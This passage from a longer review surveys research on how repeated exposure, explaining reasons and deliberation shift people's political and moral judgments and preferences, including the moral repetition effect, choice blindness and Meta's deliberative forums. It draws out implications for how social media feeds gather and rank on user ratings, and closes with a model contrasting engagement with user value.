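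Students may have wanted more foreign news because they discovered what it contained, or because they came to care more about such information. Several results support the first explanation. The encouraged students revised their estimates of how much foreign reports would add, and the effects were larger among those who had known least at the start.

In the six-month survey, the encouraged students rated the government's performance lower and thought that problems such as pollution and corruption were more severe. But there was no significant change in how much weight they thought citizens should give to economic growth, free elections, freedom of speech and other criteria when judging a government. This suggests that the students were applying much the same standards to new facts.

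Other answers look more like a change in values. At six months the encouraged students were more interested in politics, and by the end they attached more importance to living in a democracy. The second result could still follow from learning, since a student who reads about corruption may want elections as a remedy. The students were also more accepting of same-sex marriage at six months, which is harder to explain by what they learned about corruption. But Chen and Yang asked a great many questions, so a few such changes are weak evidence that values changed.

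Habit is another possible explanation, but the test for it was weak. Chen and Yang told half of the encouraged students with access that the free service would expire after 18 months. People who foresee that a habit will become expensive should be slower to form it, but these students used the tool just as much as the others. This is evidence only against a habit formed with its future price in mind. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's work on social media suggests that people take little account of the habits they are forming. If so, the warning would have made no difference even if the students were forming a habit.

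Giving newcomers an accurate description, as in the woodworking example, would help to separate learning from a change in taste. The newsletters in the first two months did nearly this by describing the blocked outlets and linking to sample articles, but demand hardly changed. This may mean that learning about the outlets was not enough and that regular reading changed what students valued. It could also mean that students ignored or doubted the newsletters and needed to read a few articles to be convinced.

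## Moral judgments of headlines seen before

The students in Beijing judged their government more harshly after reading foreign news, at least partly because they had learned new information. Moral judgments can also change when people learn nothing new. In a series of experiments since 2018, people condemned a misdeed slightly less when they had already read the same description of it. Psychologists call this the moral repetition effect. It could affect users' answers when platforms ask whether a post is harmful or good for the world, because shocking posts often spread widely and reach the same people more than once.

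### False headlines with a warning

*Misinformation and Morality* (Effron and Raj, 2019) reports four experiments and a pilot study with 2,587 people in total. They used 12 false headlines about American politics that had circulated online. In the first experiment, 138 Americans saw six of these headlines four times each and rated them on qualities such as how funny or well written they were. After a short distraction, the researchers warned them that all the headlines they were about to see were fake. Participants then rated how unethical and how acceptable it would be to publish each of the 12 headlines, six of which were new to them. The researchers combined the two ratings into a condemnation score from 0 to 100.

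The researchers chose the six repeated headlines at random for each person, so the familiar headlines were no milder on average than the new ones. The table gives the average scores in all four experiments. In the fourth, the researchers asked about sharing a headline instead of publishing it, and did not warn people that the headlines were fake.

| Experiment | People | Earlier views | New headlines | Headlines seen before | Difference |
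|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 138 | 4 | 70.44 | 66.37 | −4.07 |
| Second | 796 | 1 | 77.13 | 75.74 | −1.39 |
| Third, quick answers | 761 in both groups | 4 | 68.23 | 65.38 | −2.85 |
| Third, deliberate answers | (as above) | 4 | 71.56 | 70.11 | −1.45 |
| Fourth, no warning | 296 | 4 | 57.43 | 52.80 | −4.63 |

Participants in the first experiment condemned the familiar headlines less without believing them more, so belief does not seem to explain the difference. On a four-point scale of accuracy, they gave an average of 1.45 to the headlines they had seen and 1.43 to the new ones. Repetition makes statements seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. They usually attribute it to fluency, the ease of processing that may also make repeated pictures more likeable. The warning seems to have prevented this effect in the first experiment.

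In the fourth experiment, participants received no warning and did believe the familiar headlines more (28.89 against 24.06 out of 100). They also liked them more and thought more people had seen them. Effron and Raj emphasise that an effect on condemnation remained after they adjusted for these three ratings, but it fell by more than half, from 4.64 points to 2.00. Without a warning, then, much of the leniency may come with greater belief, liking and apparent popularity.

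Participants in the fourth experiment also chose four of the 12 headlines to pass on to people in a later study. They favoured familiar headlines, choosing an average of 2.25 familiar ones and 1.75 new ones. Because everyone had to choose four, the experiment couldn't test whether repetition makes people share more in total.

### Quick and deliberate answers

Effron and Raj suspected that a repeated headline feels true even to people who know it is false, and that this feeling makes them judge it less harshly. If so, careful thought should reduce the effect of repetition. In their third experiment, they told one group to rate the headlines quickly and follow their first instinct, and the other to ignore gut feelings, think hard and type two reasons before rating each headline.

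In a statistical model that allowed for differences between headlines, repetition lowered condemnation by 2.84 points in the quick group and 1.44 in the deliberate group. The estimated effect was about half as large with deliberation, but the difference of 1.40 points had a standard error of 0.88 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 3.1. Deliberation could therefore have removed the effect or done nothing to it. The difference was larger and statistically significant when the researchers excluded headlines that participants had mistaken for true ones, but they concluded that the evidence was insufficient.

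Deliberation more clearly raised overall condemnation, by about four points. Quick ratings of familiar headlines were therefore the furthest from the deliberate ratings. If deliberate ratings are the better guide to what people value, repetition moved quick ratings away from those values. However, the task may have made people stricter, because those who have to write two reasons about publishing a known falsehood will probably think mostly of reasons against it.

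### Anger and wrongdoing

The first experiments concerned the ethics of spreading false news. In *The Moral Repetition Effect*, Effron (2022) tested a wider range of behaviour in seven experiments with 3,301 people of 55 nationalities. Participants read about business misconduct, everyday misdeeds, violations of basic moral principles and the sharing of fake news. They judged an act less unethical and less deserving of punishment if they had already read its description.

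Effron's main explanation is desensitization. Someone who reads that a flight attendant slapped a crying baby may be furious the first time and merely annoyed the third. If people use their anger to gauge how bad an act is, they will judge the slap less harshly as their anger fades. Consistent with this, people had weaker negative feelings when they read repeated descriptions, and those with weaker feelings gave milder judgments.

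In one experiment, Effron told some participants to base their judgments on reason instead of emotion, which eliminated the moral repetition effect. This supports the emotional explanation better than a correlation between anger and condemnation could, because the instruction changed how people made their judgments. It also suggests that repetition had not changed their moral principles. If people had come to believe that slapping babies was less wrong, reasoning should have led them to the milder judgment too.

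In the earlier notation, repetition seems to have affected how people turned their values into an answer, which would make the effect a change in measurement. But Franklin and colleagues count automatic reactions as preferences, so by their definition a person's preferences have changed if they no longer get angry at a misdeed. The instruction to use reason may also have corrected the answer without bringing back the anger.

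Desensitization is at odds with the slideshow experiment described earlier, in which repetition made Chinese characters and Turkish words feel *more* intense. This may be because an unfamiliar character arouses almost no emotion at first, so repetition has little to reduce, whereas an upsetting headline provokes a strong reaction immediately.

### Fifteen days of text messages

In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) tested repeated headlines in daily life rather than in a laboratory, where people read the same headline several times within minutes and have little to distract them. They sent 607 American adults five text messages a day for 15 days, each containing a headline about corporate wrongdoing. Participants earned a few cents for replying with how interesting they found the headline.

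The researchers planned to test eight of the headlines, all false. Some of these arrived every day and others less often, and true headlines filled the remaining messages. On day 16, participants rated the eight false headlines and eight new ones. Counting this final reading, they had seen two of the false headlines 2 times, two 4 times, two 8 times and two 16 times. The researchers rotated the headlines across participants so that each one appeared equally often at every count.

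Participants rated the behaviour in repeated headlines as less unethical than the behaviour in new ones, with averages of 79.40 and 80.85 out of 100. The standardised effect ($d_z$), which divides the average difference by how much that difference varies between people, was 0.12. In two of Effron's laboratory experiments with similar headlines, the drop was about three points and $d_z$ was 0.25. Distraction and delay may have weakened the effect outside the laboratory, though the texting experiment also differed in other ways.

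Few participants seem to have given milder ratings to please the researchers. When asked what the study was about, only 3 of the 607 mentioned a link between exposure and moral judgment, and another 14 mentioned desensitization or changing feelings.

Condemnation fell with the logarithm of the number of views. If $C(n)$ is the fitted rating after $n$ views, then

$$C(n) = 80.82 - 0.80\ln n$$

and the change from the first view to the sixteenth is

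$$-0.80 \times \ln 16 \approx -2.2$$

The fitted rating falls from 80.8 to 78.6, a drop of 2.2 points (95% confidence interval about 1.0 to 3.5). Each doubling of the number of views lowers the rating by 0.55 points, so half the drop occurs by the fourth view.

An earlier experiment by Effron found that condemnation fell between the first and second readings but not between the second and sixth. Pillai and colleagues suggest that later repetitions have effects too small to detect easily. That is true of each one alone, but there are four repetitions between the second reading and the sixth. On a logarithmic curve, those four together should lower condemnation about 1.6 times as much as the first repetition does. Diminishing returns therefore don't explain the earlier result, which may have been due to chance or to something about packing the readings into a few minutes.

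### What the anger ratings can explain

Participants also rated how angry each headline made them and how unusual the behaviour seemed. Pillai and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Let $R$ be 1 for a repeated headline and 0 for a new one. Leaving out the terms for individual people and headlines, the analysis fits

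$$\text{anger} = a_0 + aR$$

$$\text{condemnation} = c_0 + cR + b \times \text{anger} + d \times \text{unusualness}$$

The product $ab$ estimates the effect that passes through anger. It was −0.97 points (95% confidence interval −1.61 to −0.32), about two-thirds of the total effect of −1.43. A similar calculation for unusualness gave −0.25 points. People may mistake familiar acts for common ones and judge common acts less severely, though Effron's earlier experiments gave this idea only mixed support.

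The equations rest on the assumption that anger influences condemnation, but the influence could run the other way. A person who has decided that an act isn't so bad may report less anger about it. Participants gave both ratings in the same survey, so the data don't establish which came first. Boredom with a headline could also lower both ratings. Pillai and colleagues acknowledge that mediation analysis cannot establish causes, and Effron's reason instruction remains the better evidence that emotion plays a part.

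### More believable and less wrong

The researchers did not reveal until the end that the test headlines were false, so participants also had to judge whether they were true. Repeated headlines scored 51.12 for truth on a 100-point scale, and new ones 47.33. The rating rose by 1.49 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the number of views, or 4.1 points between 1 view and 16. In earlier research, repetition had a larger effect on truth ratings of trivia, about 4.2 points per unit.

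People believed a repeated report more but condemned the act less, although a real misdeed might be expected to upset them more than an invented one. Pillai and colleagues suggest that people excuse real wrongdoing to preserve their belief that the world is just, so greater belief in a report would make them more lenient. The evidence for this is weak. The estimated effect through belief was only −0.08 points, and the link between belief and condemnation was not statistically significant once the analysis accounted for anger and unusualness.

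In a survey, users who had seen a widely shared false post many times would rate it as more accurate and the behaviour it described as less objectionable, although seeing it again had given them no new evidence about either.

### Replications by other researchers

Effron took part in all these experiments, so work by other teams is a useful check. Orchinik, Bhui and Rand (2025), in *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation*, repeated the research on false news with a newer and larger set of headlines. Their study was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan and agreed to publish before they collected their data, so the results would be published even if they were disappointing. They found that repetition clearly reduced moral condemnation, so the original result did not depend on the 12 political headlines from around the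 time of Trump's election.

Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *True and Moral by Repetition*, found a similar effect with positive stereotypes, such as the idea that Italians are family-oriented. They showed people 20 stereotypes for two seconds each, then asked 90 of them how wrong it would be to apply each of 40 stereotypes to someone new. The average wrongness rating was 42.10 out of 100 for the stereotypes they had just seen and 44.20 for the rest. Another 90 people rated how true the stereotypes were and gave higher ratings to the repeated ones.

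The drop in condemnation was statistically significant, but the researchers' Bayesian analysis found only weak support for it. If the drop is real, it is hard to reconcile with the logarithmic curve, under which one more exposure should change almost nothing, since most people have already heard these stereotypes many times. Recent exposures may count for more than the lifetime total. If so, a platform couldn't assume that a user's recent feed has no effect on their views about familiar subjects.

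### Reports from several sources

On a feed, people often hear about a scandal from several accounts or news outlets, each with its own wording. *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation* (2025) proposes that this repetition dulls people's anger but also leads them to infer that others are paying attention to the act, which suggests that it is notorious and therefore serious. National Affairs reports that five experiments with 3,939 people tested this idea.

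In one study, 1,003 British participants read headlines about corporate wrongdoing that appeared to come from different news outlets. They condemned an act 1.87 points less if they had already seen other headlines about it. In another, 807 people read identical headlines that different social media users had supposedly shared, and condemnation fell by 3.09 points. The effect therefore does not require an exact repeat, so these results are more relevant to feeds than those from experiments that repeat a single picture or tune.

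According to the paper's online supplement, the new experiments together showed a smaller effect than the 3.11-point drop in two of Effron's earlier ones, in which nothing indicated how many people had spread the news. The researchers take the difference as support for their model. But the experiment with social media users found almost exactly the same drop as the earlier ones, even though it also signalled that several people had shared each story. The smaller drop with news outlets might come from the varied wording, since each new headline is less of a repetition. An experiment that varied the number of sources and the wording separately could distinguish between these explanations.

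### Asking for reason and asking about accuracy

An accuracy prompt is a question or reminder that makes people consider whether something is true. A platform could show one when a user first sees a post, which might make the user's later judgments of it more reflective.

Asking people to judge whether headlines are true when they first see them can reduce the effect of repetition on belief, known as the illusory truth effect. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* (Calvillo and Smelter, 2020) reports two experiments. In the first, 172 Americans rated headlines for either interest or truthfulness, then rated the accuracy of those headlines and some new ones on a four-point scale. Repetition noticeably raised belief among people who had first rated interest, but not among those who had first rated truthfulness. The difference between the groups wasn't statistically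 significant, but the same pattern appeared in a second experiment designed to be large enough to test that difference.

Most of the change in Calvillo and Smelter's first experiment involved true headlines. Among people who had rated interest, repetition raised perceived accuracy by 0.22 points for true headlines but only 0.07 for false ones, so there was little false belief for the prompt to prevent. They also describe earlier research by Brashier and colleagues, in which judging truth at the first reading protected people from the effect of repetition only if they knew enough to recognise a falsehood. A prompt to think about accuracy does not give people that knowledge.

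Orchinik and colleagues tested whether accuracy questions also change the effect of repetition on moral condemnation. They reasoned that people who aren't thinking about whether a headline is true may be less outraged that it is false. They found insufficient evidence that the questions had any influence, though a small one is still possible.

An accuracy prompt would probably have a limited effect on moral judgments. In Effron and Raj's first experiment, people knew the headlines were false and still condemned the repeated ones less. The prompt directs attention to whether a headline is true, but desensitization affects how strongly people react to the headline. Effron's instruction to rely on reason rather than feelings addresses that reaction more directly.

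This makes the reason instruction the more promising form of reflection here, but it may be hard to use on a feed. Participants in these studies were paid for their attention, while a user who answers a survey card with one tap may ignore an instruction. Writing down reasons takes still more effort, and it also affects what people say they prefer.

Asking people to deliberate may improve their survey answers without changing their behaviour. In Effron and Raj's third experiment, having seen a headline before made people less inclined to block or unfollow someone who posted it. The drop was 0.19 points on a seven-point scale in the quick group and 0.15 in the deliberate group, so there is no clear sign that deliberation reduced the effect. If a platform asked for reasoned judgments in its surveys but also used blocking as a ranking signal, repetition could still influence the feed through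 blocking.

Imagining that others will see their answers doesn't seem to help people either. In the experiment with social media users, the researchers asked half the participants to imagine that their ratings would be public, expecting this to weaken the effect. But repetition lowered condemnation by 3.92 points in the public group and 2.25 in the private one, a difference that could be due to chance.

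### How much one to three points matter

A drop of one to three points leaves people's moral views largely intact. In the texting experiment, the fitted score for the wrongdoing was still nearly 79 out of 100 after 16 views. If the logarithmic formula held indefinitely, which is doubtful, a ten-point drop would take about 270,000 views.

The act described in a headline affected how harshly people condemned it much more than how often they had read about it. The standard deviation of average condemnation across headlines was about 11.5 points, roughly five times the fitted change between 1 view and 16. The effect of repetition is also hard to see in any one person. If individual differences follow a bell curve, a $d_z$ of 0.12 means that about 55% of people rated the repeated headlines less harshly on average than the new ones, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

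Pillai and colleagues argue that a small effect could still matter across millions of users. Whether it does depends on how a platform uses their ratings. Suppose a platform hides posts it predicts a user will rate above some level of harm, and that ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 points (an invented figure). A 2.2-point drop would then move at most about 3% of ratings below the cutoff. On a large platform, that could leave many thousands of posts visible to people who would have objected the first time.

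This leniency would most benefit the posts that people see most often. If two posts are equally objectionable and one has gone viral, repeat viewers will rate the viral one more leniently. A platform could reduce this bias by asking people to rate a post the first time they see it. Alternatively, it could record how many times each person has seen a post and compare only ratings given after the same number of views.

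## Judgments given after reasoning or deliberation

Effron removed the moral repetition effect in one experiment by telling people to rely on reason, so reflection can sometimes undo an effect of exposure. But reflection can also change an answer by itself. When people explain a preference, the reasons they think of and can put into words may not be what made them like the thing.

### Jams and college courses

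Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' opinions of strawberry jams with those of trained experts. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from the book *Open Minded*, describes the procedure. Students tasted five jams that the experts judged to range from good to bad. Half then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university major. Finally, everyone rated the jams.

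The jam ratings of students who had written about their major correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ranking. Among students who had explained their taste in jam, the correlation was 0.11.

In a second experiment, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons for liking or disliking the courses, and others considered every piece of information about every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion (ratings by earlier students) than a control group's did. Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009), in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*, report that considering everything did more harm than analysing reasons. Wilson and Schooler think it did harm in a different way. Almost any course has some good and some bad points, so people who consider them all may see less difference between the courses.

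The MIT Press Reader raises two problems with the jam experiment. Students may have thought the researchers would check their ratings against their reasons, and so tried to make the two match. Most students also wrote their reasons only after tasting all five jams, when they may have begun to forget or confuse the flavours. In an early version, five students wrote about each jam straight after tasting it, and they agreed more closely with the experts. Five students are too few to be conclusive, but poor memory could explain some of the result.

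Agreement with experts is also an odd test of a preference. A student who enjoys a jam that experts dislike hasn't made a mistake, and neither has someone who enjoys videos that critics dislike. To show that giving reasons leads people to make worse choices, researchers need evidence that those people later become less happy with what they chose.

### Posters to take home

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) looked for such evidence in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*. They showed five posters to 43 women at the University of Virginia, one at a time. Two posters reproduced paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break".

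The researchers randomly assigned 22 women to write about why they liked or disliked each poster. They told these women that nobody would collect the answers, which the experimenter later threw away. The other 21 women wrote about their studies and career plans. All 43 women then rated the posters, and the experimenter surprised each one by offering her a poster to take home. The experimenter left the room while each woman chose, and the posters were rolled up with the blank side out, so she could not see which one the woman took.

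Another experimenter, who did not know which group each woman had been in, telephoned 40 of them at the end of the semester, about three and a half weeks later for most. She asked whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up, whether they planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what price they would sell it for. The researchers converted the answers to a common scale on which zero is the average.

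| Measure | Wrote about their studies | Wrote reasons about the posters |
|---|---|---|
| Average liking for the art posters (1 to 9) | 7.05 | 6.05 |
| Average liking for the humorous posters (1 to 9) | 3.88 | 5.46 |
| Women who took an art poster | 20 of 21 | 14 of 22 |
| Earlier liking for the poster they took (1 to 9) | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| Later satisfaction (standardised) | 0.26 | −0.26 |

Women who had given reasons were more likely to take a humorous poster. At the time, they liked their choice at least as much as the other women did, but they were less satisfied weeks later. A platform that asked for their opinion just after they wrote their reasons would have recorded high approval for posters that some of them would soon like less.

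### Reasons that are easy to put into words

Wilson and colleagues explain the result by how people weigh the features of what they judge. Someone may like a Monet mainly for a mood that is hard to describe. When asked to explain their opinion, they find it easier to say that the subject is dull or that they don't care for one of the colours. They then adopt the opinion that these reasons imply.

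A small model shows how this can reverse a preference. Suppose a person's liking for a poster is

$$L = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

where $x_1$ is the appeal of its mood and $x_2$ is the appeal of the features that are easy to name, such as a joke. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ show how much each counts. Let the Monet score 8 for mood and 3 for nameable features, and let the cat score 3 and 8. (All these figures are invented.) If mood normally has a weight of 0.8 and nameable features have 0.2, the Monet gets 7 and the cat 4. If writing reasons changes the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, the Monet gets 5 and the cat 6. The person now prefers the cat, although they have learned nothing new about either poster.

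Once the cat poster is on the wall, the person no longer lists reasons when they look at it. If they go back to weighing a poster's qualities as they usually do, they like the cat less and wish they had taken the Monet. By this account, giving reasons changes their judgment temporarily without shifting their preference, but by then they have already acted on that judgment.

The women's written reasons fit the first half of this explanation. On average, they gave 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, compared with 1.59 and 1.20 for each art poster. The opinion implied by a woman's reasons correlated with her ratings at an average of 0.93. A wish to seem consistent is less likely to explain this correlation than it was in the jam experiment, because the women thought nobody would read their reasons.

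The evidence that old preferences returned is weaker. A return to old preferences would not explain why women who gave reasons but still took an art poster were less satisfied later, averaging −0.10 against 0.23 for art-poster owners in the other group. If all the women who gave reasons had been as satisfied as the art-poster owners among them, the gap between the two groups would still have been about three-quarters as large. The samples are small and the women chose their own posters, so this comparison is not decisive. Wilson and colleagues accept that their data cannot firmly establish that old preferences returned.

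Repeated exposure could also have affected satisfaction. A woman who hung a poster in her room saw it every day, and people may tire of a joke faster than of a painting of water lilies, much as viewers tired of Kinkade's paintings faster than of Millais's. Boredom with the humorous posters could account for some of the later dissatisfaction, even if none of the women returned to their earlier way of judging. This boredom would not explain the lower satisfaction among women who gave reasons and took an art poster.

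### When giving reasons does less harm

Giving reasons may reduce later satisfaction less among people who know the subject. Among women who had taken few art courses, those who gave reasons averaged −0.54 on later satisfaction, compared with 0.21 for those who did not. Among women who had taken more, the averages were −0.02 and 0.14. Wilson and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable people's opinions about a subject tend to agree with each other, so any reasons they think of will support roughly the judgment they already held. But the difference between the more and less knowledgeable women could easily be due to chance, and data on art courses were missing for the first eight participants.

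The kind of object probably matters too. People can usually explain why they like a can opener, because the good reasons are few and easy to name. By the same logic, viewers may give sound reasons for liking a video on fixing a tap but poor ones for liking a comedian.

Thorsteinson and Withrow tested how giving reasons affects judgments of material that is already in words. They showed 153 students 15 pieces of information about each of four apartments, with each piece shown for four seconds. Some students rated the apartments immediately. Others first spent four minutes thinking about them, listing reasons for and against them, or doing an unrelated memory task. The ratings did not differ significantly between these groups.

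This result counts against the broad claim that giving reasons makes judgments worse, but the study did not repeat the jam or poster experiment. Students read every feature of an apartment as a written statement, so no important feature was hard to put into words. The researchers also made one apartment the best by giving it the most good features, so students who just remembered more good points than bad ones would have chosen correctly.

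Thorsteinson and Withrow describe an experiment by Halberstadt and Levine in which people predicted the winners of college basketball games. Those who had analysed their reasons predicted worse than those who relied on their gut feelings. The game results provide an objective standard, which avoids the problem of deciding who counts as an expert, but predicting a winner is different from knowing what one likes.

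These findings don't show that people generally choose better when they don't think. Wilson and Schooler claimed only that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making." In an early experiment by Ap Dijksterhuis and others, 60% of people picked the best of four imaginary cars after being distracted, compared with 25% of those who had thought carefully. The MIT Press Reader reports that many researchers could not reproduce this advantage, and that a later experiment with almost 400 people found none. In other studies, most people chose the option that best fitted their own ratings of what mattered, regardless of how they had been told to think.

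The order in which a platform asks its questions may therefore matter. If it asks "Why did you like this video?" before asking for a rating, the rating may reflect whichever reasons were easiest to put into words. Wilson and colleagues cite experiments in which people who concentrated on their feelings, without explaining them, did not change their attitudes in this way. A survey could ask viewers how a video made them feel, then ask for a rating, and then ask for reasons. This order might suit music or comedy better than health advice, where a reason such as "the doctor cited no evidence" ought to change the rating.

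### Reasons for a choice they did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested whether people would defend a choice they had not made. They showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, they used sleight of hand to give the person the photograph they had not chosen, then asked them to explain their choice.

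People usually failed to notice the switch and explained why they preferred the face in front of them. Johansson and colleagues call this failure choice blindness. Johansson told BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that some participants noticed but were too embarrassed to say so.

The same trick works with tastes and smells. After people chose between two jams or two teas, experimenters secretly switched the samples, and people detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

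The explanations in these experiments cannot accurately report why people made their original choice, because they describe a choice that never happened. This doesn't show that people always invent their reasons. Someone who picked a face for its smile and is then handed a photograph of an unsmiling face has to give some other reason, while someone explaining an ordinary choice may know why they made it. But people can give fluent reasons in either case, so fluency is poor evidence that an explanation is accurate.

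Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether misleading people about their own answers could have lasting effects on their political opinions, which they might be expected to know well. In the first experiment, 140 people answered questions about current political issues. The researchers then showed them some of their answers, after secretly changing a number of these to the opposite position.

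One group only had to confirm the displayed answers, while the other also had to give arguments for them. Participants corrected some of the altered answers but left many uncorrected, and some argued for a position they had rejected a few minutes earlier. Both groups answered the questions again later in the session and a week afterwards.

Opinions moved towards the altered answers, and the change was still present after a week. The change was considerably larger in the group that had argued for the altered answers. Strandberg, in *The malleability of political attitudes*, also concludes that such reasoning is important in changing attitudes.

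Both groups saw false records of their own opinions, so misremembering an answer cannot by itself explain why the change was larger in the group that had to argue. People in that group may have persuaded themselves, or they may have remembered the false answer better because they had worked on it. The change outlasted the session, but a week is short compared with the months over which a feed operates, and the experiment does not show that people permanently changed what they valued.

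In the jam and poster experiments, giving reasons changed people's opinions because some true reasons were easier to express than others. Here, people started from the false belief that they had given a particular answer, and reasoning reinforced that belief. More reflection of this kind would have made the error worse unless it led them to question whether they had given that answer.

Feed tools that turn an interview into a written specification, as in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, have a similar weakness. If the software summarises the interview wrongly, the person may approve the summary and even explain why it is right. A safer check would show people two summaries, one of them someone else's, and test whether they can pick out their own.

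### Philosophers and the order of the cases

People with more practice at reasoning might be harder to mislead. Professional moral philosophers are a strong test of this idea because they spend years examining their judgments about hypothetical cases. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman studied them in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012).

Some of the cases came from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can save them by turning a switch that sends the trolley towards one other person. In another, the bystander can save them only by pushing someone into the trolley's path. Many people accept turning the switch but reject pushing, and some philosophers justify this with the doctrine of double effect. It holds that it can be permissible to cause a death as a side effect of doing good, even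 when it would be wrong to cause a death as a means to the same good.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers, other academics and people outside universities to judge moral cases, and varied the order in which they read them. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as it affected those of the other two groups. The philosophers then said whether they accepted general principles such as the doctrine of double effect, and their answers depended substantially on the order of the cases.

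The effect on principles is more surprising, because one might expect philosophers to use principles to correct hasty judgments about cases. Someone who has just given the same verdict on both cases may reject a principle that separates them, because accepting it would make their answers inconsistent. By trying to be consistent, they would let the first case influence their judgment of the principle.

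In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and asked them to reflect, encouraging them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. The experiment also included a problem about a deadly disease that described the same outcomes either as lives saved or as lives lost.

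The delay did not reduce the effects of order or wording. Philosophers were no less susceptible than other academics. The effects were also no smaller among participants who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue or were experts on it.

This seems to conflict with the suggestion that knowledge protected some of the women in the poster experiment. Knowing about art may give people reasons that agree with each other, whereas philosophers know strong arguments on both sides of a trolley case, so a small influence could change their answer. The poster finding was also statistically weak and may be wrong.

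Pausing during a questionnaire is a mild form of reflection, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen if philosophers discussed the cases for a day with colleagues who had read them in the opposite order. But the pause is fairly close to what a platform could ask of its users. It worked less well than Effron's instruction, perhaps because he told people what to set aside. The philosophers had to consider alternative versions in general, and may never have suspected that the order of the cases was affecting them.

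### Meta's Community Forums

In the experiments so far, people mostly reasoned alone for a few minutes. Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised, gives participants more time, more information and other people to argue with. The organisers recruit a sample meant to resemble the population and poll it on a set of proposals. Participants then read a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, discuss them in small groups and put questions to experts. They then answer the poll again, so the organisers can measure how far their considered judgments differ from their first answers.

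Meta has used this method in its Community Forums, which it runs with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In a 2022 forum, participants from dozens of countries considered what Meta should do about bullying and harassment in virtual reality. In another, in 2023, people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. The small groups met by video, and software rather than a human moderator managed speaking turns.

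Group deliberation addresses some of the objections to private reflection. A person who can think of only one reason for a view will hear others, including some they would have struggled to put into words. Members of the group will also have seen different content in their feeds beforehand. But a group may favour views that are easy to defend aloud, much as the women favoured posters that were easy to praise in writing.

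The briefing is also a new influence on participants' judgments. A briefing that presents harassment mainly as a problem of detection may make people keener on monitoring than one that gives equal space to privacy. Meta also chose the subjects of the forums, and participants rated proposals that the organisers had prepared. If every proposal assumed that a feature would open, the poll would not record that a group preferred to keep it closed until it was safer.

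Supporters of deliberative polling can reply that this influence is easier to examine than a feed's. The method calls for outside advisers to check the briefing for balance, and critics can read the briefing too. The forums also used a control group, whose members answered the polls without deliberating. The effect of the whole event is the change among participants minus the change in the control group, the same comparison used for the prices people put on Facebook.

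In a hypothetical study, support for a proposal rises from 50% to 62% among those who deliberate and from 50% to 53% in the control group. Deliberation accounts for nine of the 12 percentage points gained by the first group, and the other three would have happened anyway, perhaps because of something in the news.

Comparison with the control group shows how much the event changed people's answers, but not whether the briefing was balanced. A slanted briefing and a balanced one could both produce a nine-point rise. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of reading the briefing from the effects of the discussion or the experts' replies.

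To measure the influence of the briefing, the organisers could have two teams with opposing views each write one, then randomly assign each small group to read one of the two. If support ended at 62% after one briefing and 55% after the other, the choice of author would have made a difference of seven percentage points. They could test the list of options in the same way, by adding a proposal for half the groups. These tests are simple in a forum because everyone in a group reads the same few pages. They would be much harder with feeds, because each participant has already seen thousands of posts in an order that nobody else did.

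## Models of a feed that ranks on answers it has influenced

Researchers can't observe how the same person's preferences would have changed on a different feed, so they have written mathematical models of how a feed might affect its users. Each model is a proposal about $g$, the function from the woodworking channel example that turns an old preference and past exposure into a new preference.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

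Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a user as two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, while the reflective self considers whether it is worth the time. For example, a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips may love chips, or may wish the host would take the bowl away. In the model, the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, and the platform wants to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour.

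A user watches items one after another. Each is worth $\bar{v}$ on average to the reflective self, and after each one there is a probability $q$ that the user still wants more. Once they have had enough, further items are worth nothing to them. Every item also costs $W$, the value of what they could have done instead. With probability $p$, an item hooks the impulsive self, and the user goes straight on to the next one without thinking about leaving. If the user opens the app at all, the expected value $S$ and length $T$ of a session are

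$$E[S] = \frac{\bar{v} - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The term $1/(1-q)$ is the number of items the person wanted to watch, and $p/(1-p)$ is the number they watch after that because they are hooked.

With $\bar{v} = 3$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, a session lasts two items on average and is worth 4 if nothing hooks the user ($p = 0$). At $p = 0.5$ it lasts three items and is worth 3. At $p = 0.8$ it lasts six items and is worth nothing, and if $p$ rises any further, the user stops opening the app. A platform that tracked only session length would see engagement triple and then fall to zero. Engagement is not always this misleading, because gripping videos may also be more valuable, and session length and value can then rise together up to a point.

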